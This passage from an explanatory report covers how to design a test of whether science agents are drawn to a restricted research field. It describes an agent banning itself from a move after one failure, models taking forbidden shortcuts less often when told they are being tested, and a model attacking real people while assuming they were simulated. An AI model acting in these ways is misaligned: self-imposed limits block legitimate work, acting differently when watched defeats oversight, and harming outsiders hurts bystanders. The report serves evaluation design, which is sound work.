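An agent may also ban itself from trying something after a single failure. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 5 playing a gem-combining game. After one combination failed, the agent wrote that it should never combine gems of that level. It then treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating the same plan. This is a single example, but an agent whose first experiment in the restricted field failed could look indifferent or obedient for the same reason. The dye test should therefore give some agents an early success in the restricted field and others an early failure.

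### Methods from safety tests of science agents

In 2026, researchers also tested whether science agents help with harmful requests. Their methods are useful here, although whether an agent is curious is a different question.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent the same 50 requests to a language model alone and to the same model inside software that makes it a chemistry agent. They reported the difference, which separates weaknesses of the model from those the software introduces. They counted explicit refusals separately, because an agent that fails to answer through a technical error hasn't refused. Similarly, in the dye test, an agent that crashes while trying to enter hasn't chosen to stay out. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating such tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the way they work together changes.

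Checking each step separately can also miss visits. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker that judges each use of a tool together with everything the agent did before it, because several harmless steps can add up to a hazardous project. An agent in the dye test might never open the restricted field but rebuild one of its experiments from several permitted calculations, and that should count as a visit. *SciTrace* also scores the quality of the research alongside its safety, which would reveal an agent that avoids hazards by doing little.

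Outsiders would struggle to run these checks on most existing systems, because they can't count an agent's visits to the restricted field without an activity log. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), found that 83% of 24 research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or activity logs needed to reproduce a run.

### How the test can mislead

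Short runs miss detours that bring reward only later and attraction that develops as the agent runs out of permitted work. They also give an agent that learns by trial and error little chance to discover that the restricted field is rewarding. A test should therefore last as long as the planned project, or start from saved agents that have already worked for that long.

An agent that never understood the ban will split its visits evenly and look indifferent. An agent that did understand it may forget it later. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ignored explicit rules about exploration time and paper length. The designers should therefore repeat the comprehension check at the end of each run. But an agent that understands a rule may still fail to plan around it. In another game in *Learn2Play Bench*, an agent assigning guests to rooms had written down which guests must not be neighbours. It still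 filled the rooms carelessly, until no safe room remained for the last guest.

The hardest problem is that the agent may realise it is being tested, and watching it closely may not reveal whether it has. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch an AI system's bad behaviour are weakening. There is some evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. In brief and tentative experiments described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, took them in 57% and 53%.

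*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Designers of the dye test could measure the effect by telling the agent in half the runs that it is being tested. If it enters the restricted field less often in those runs, the other runs probably understate its interest too, because it may have guessed that they were tests. Designers can make guessing harder by placing the choice inside an ordinary project and giving a believable reason for the ban, such as that another team owns the data on those dyes. However, results from a harmless topic may not carry over to a dangerous one. A model trained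 to refuse dangerous chemistry might stay away from class K but ignore an arbitrary rule about dyes, or it might obey the rule about dyes only because nothing valuable is at stake.

Signs of attraction deserve more weight than signs of obedience. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. If the solvent agent enters the restricted field and says the ban was obviously a test, the designers should still count the visit as a sign of attraction.
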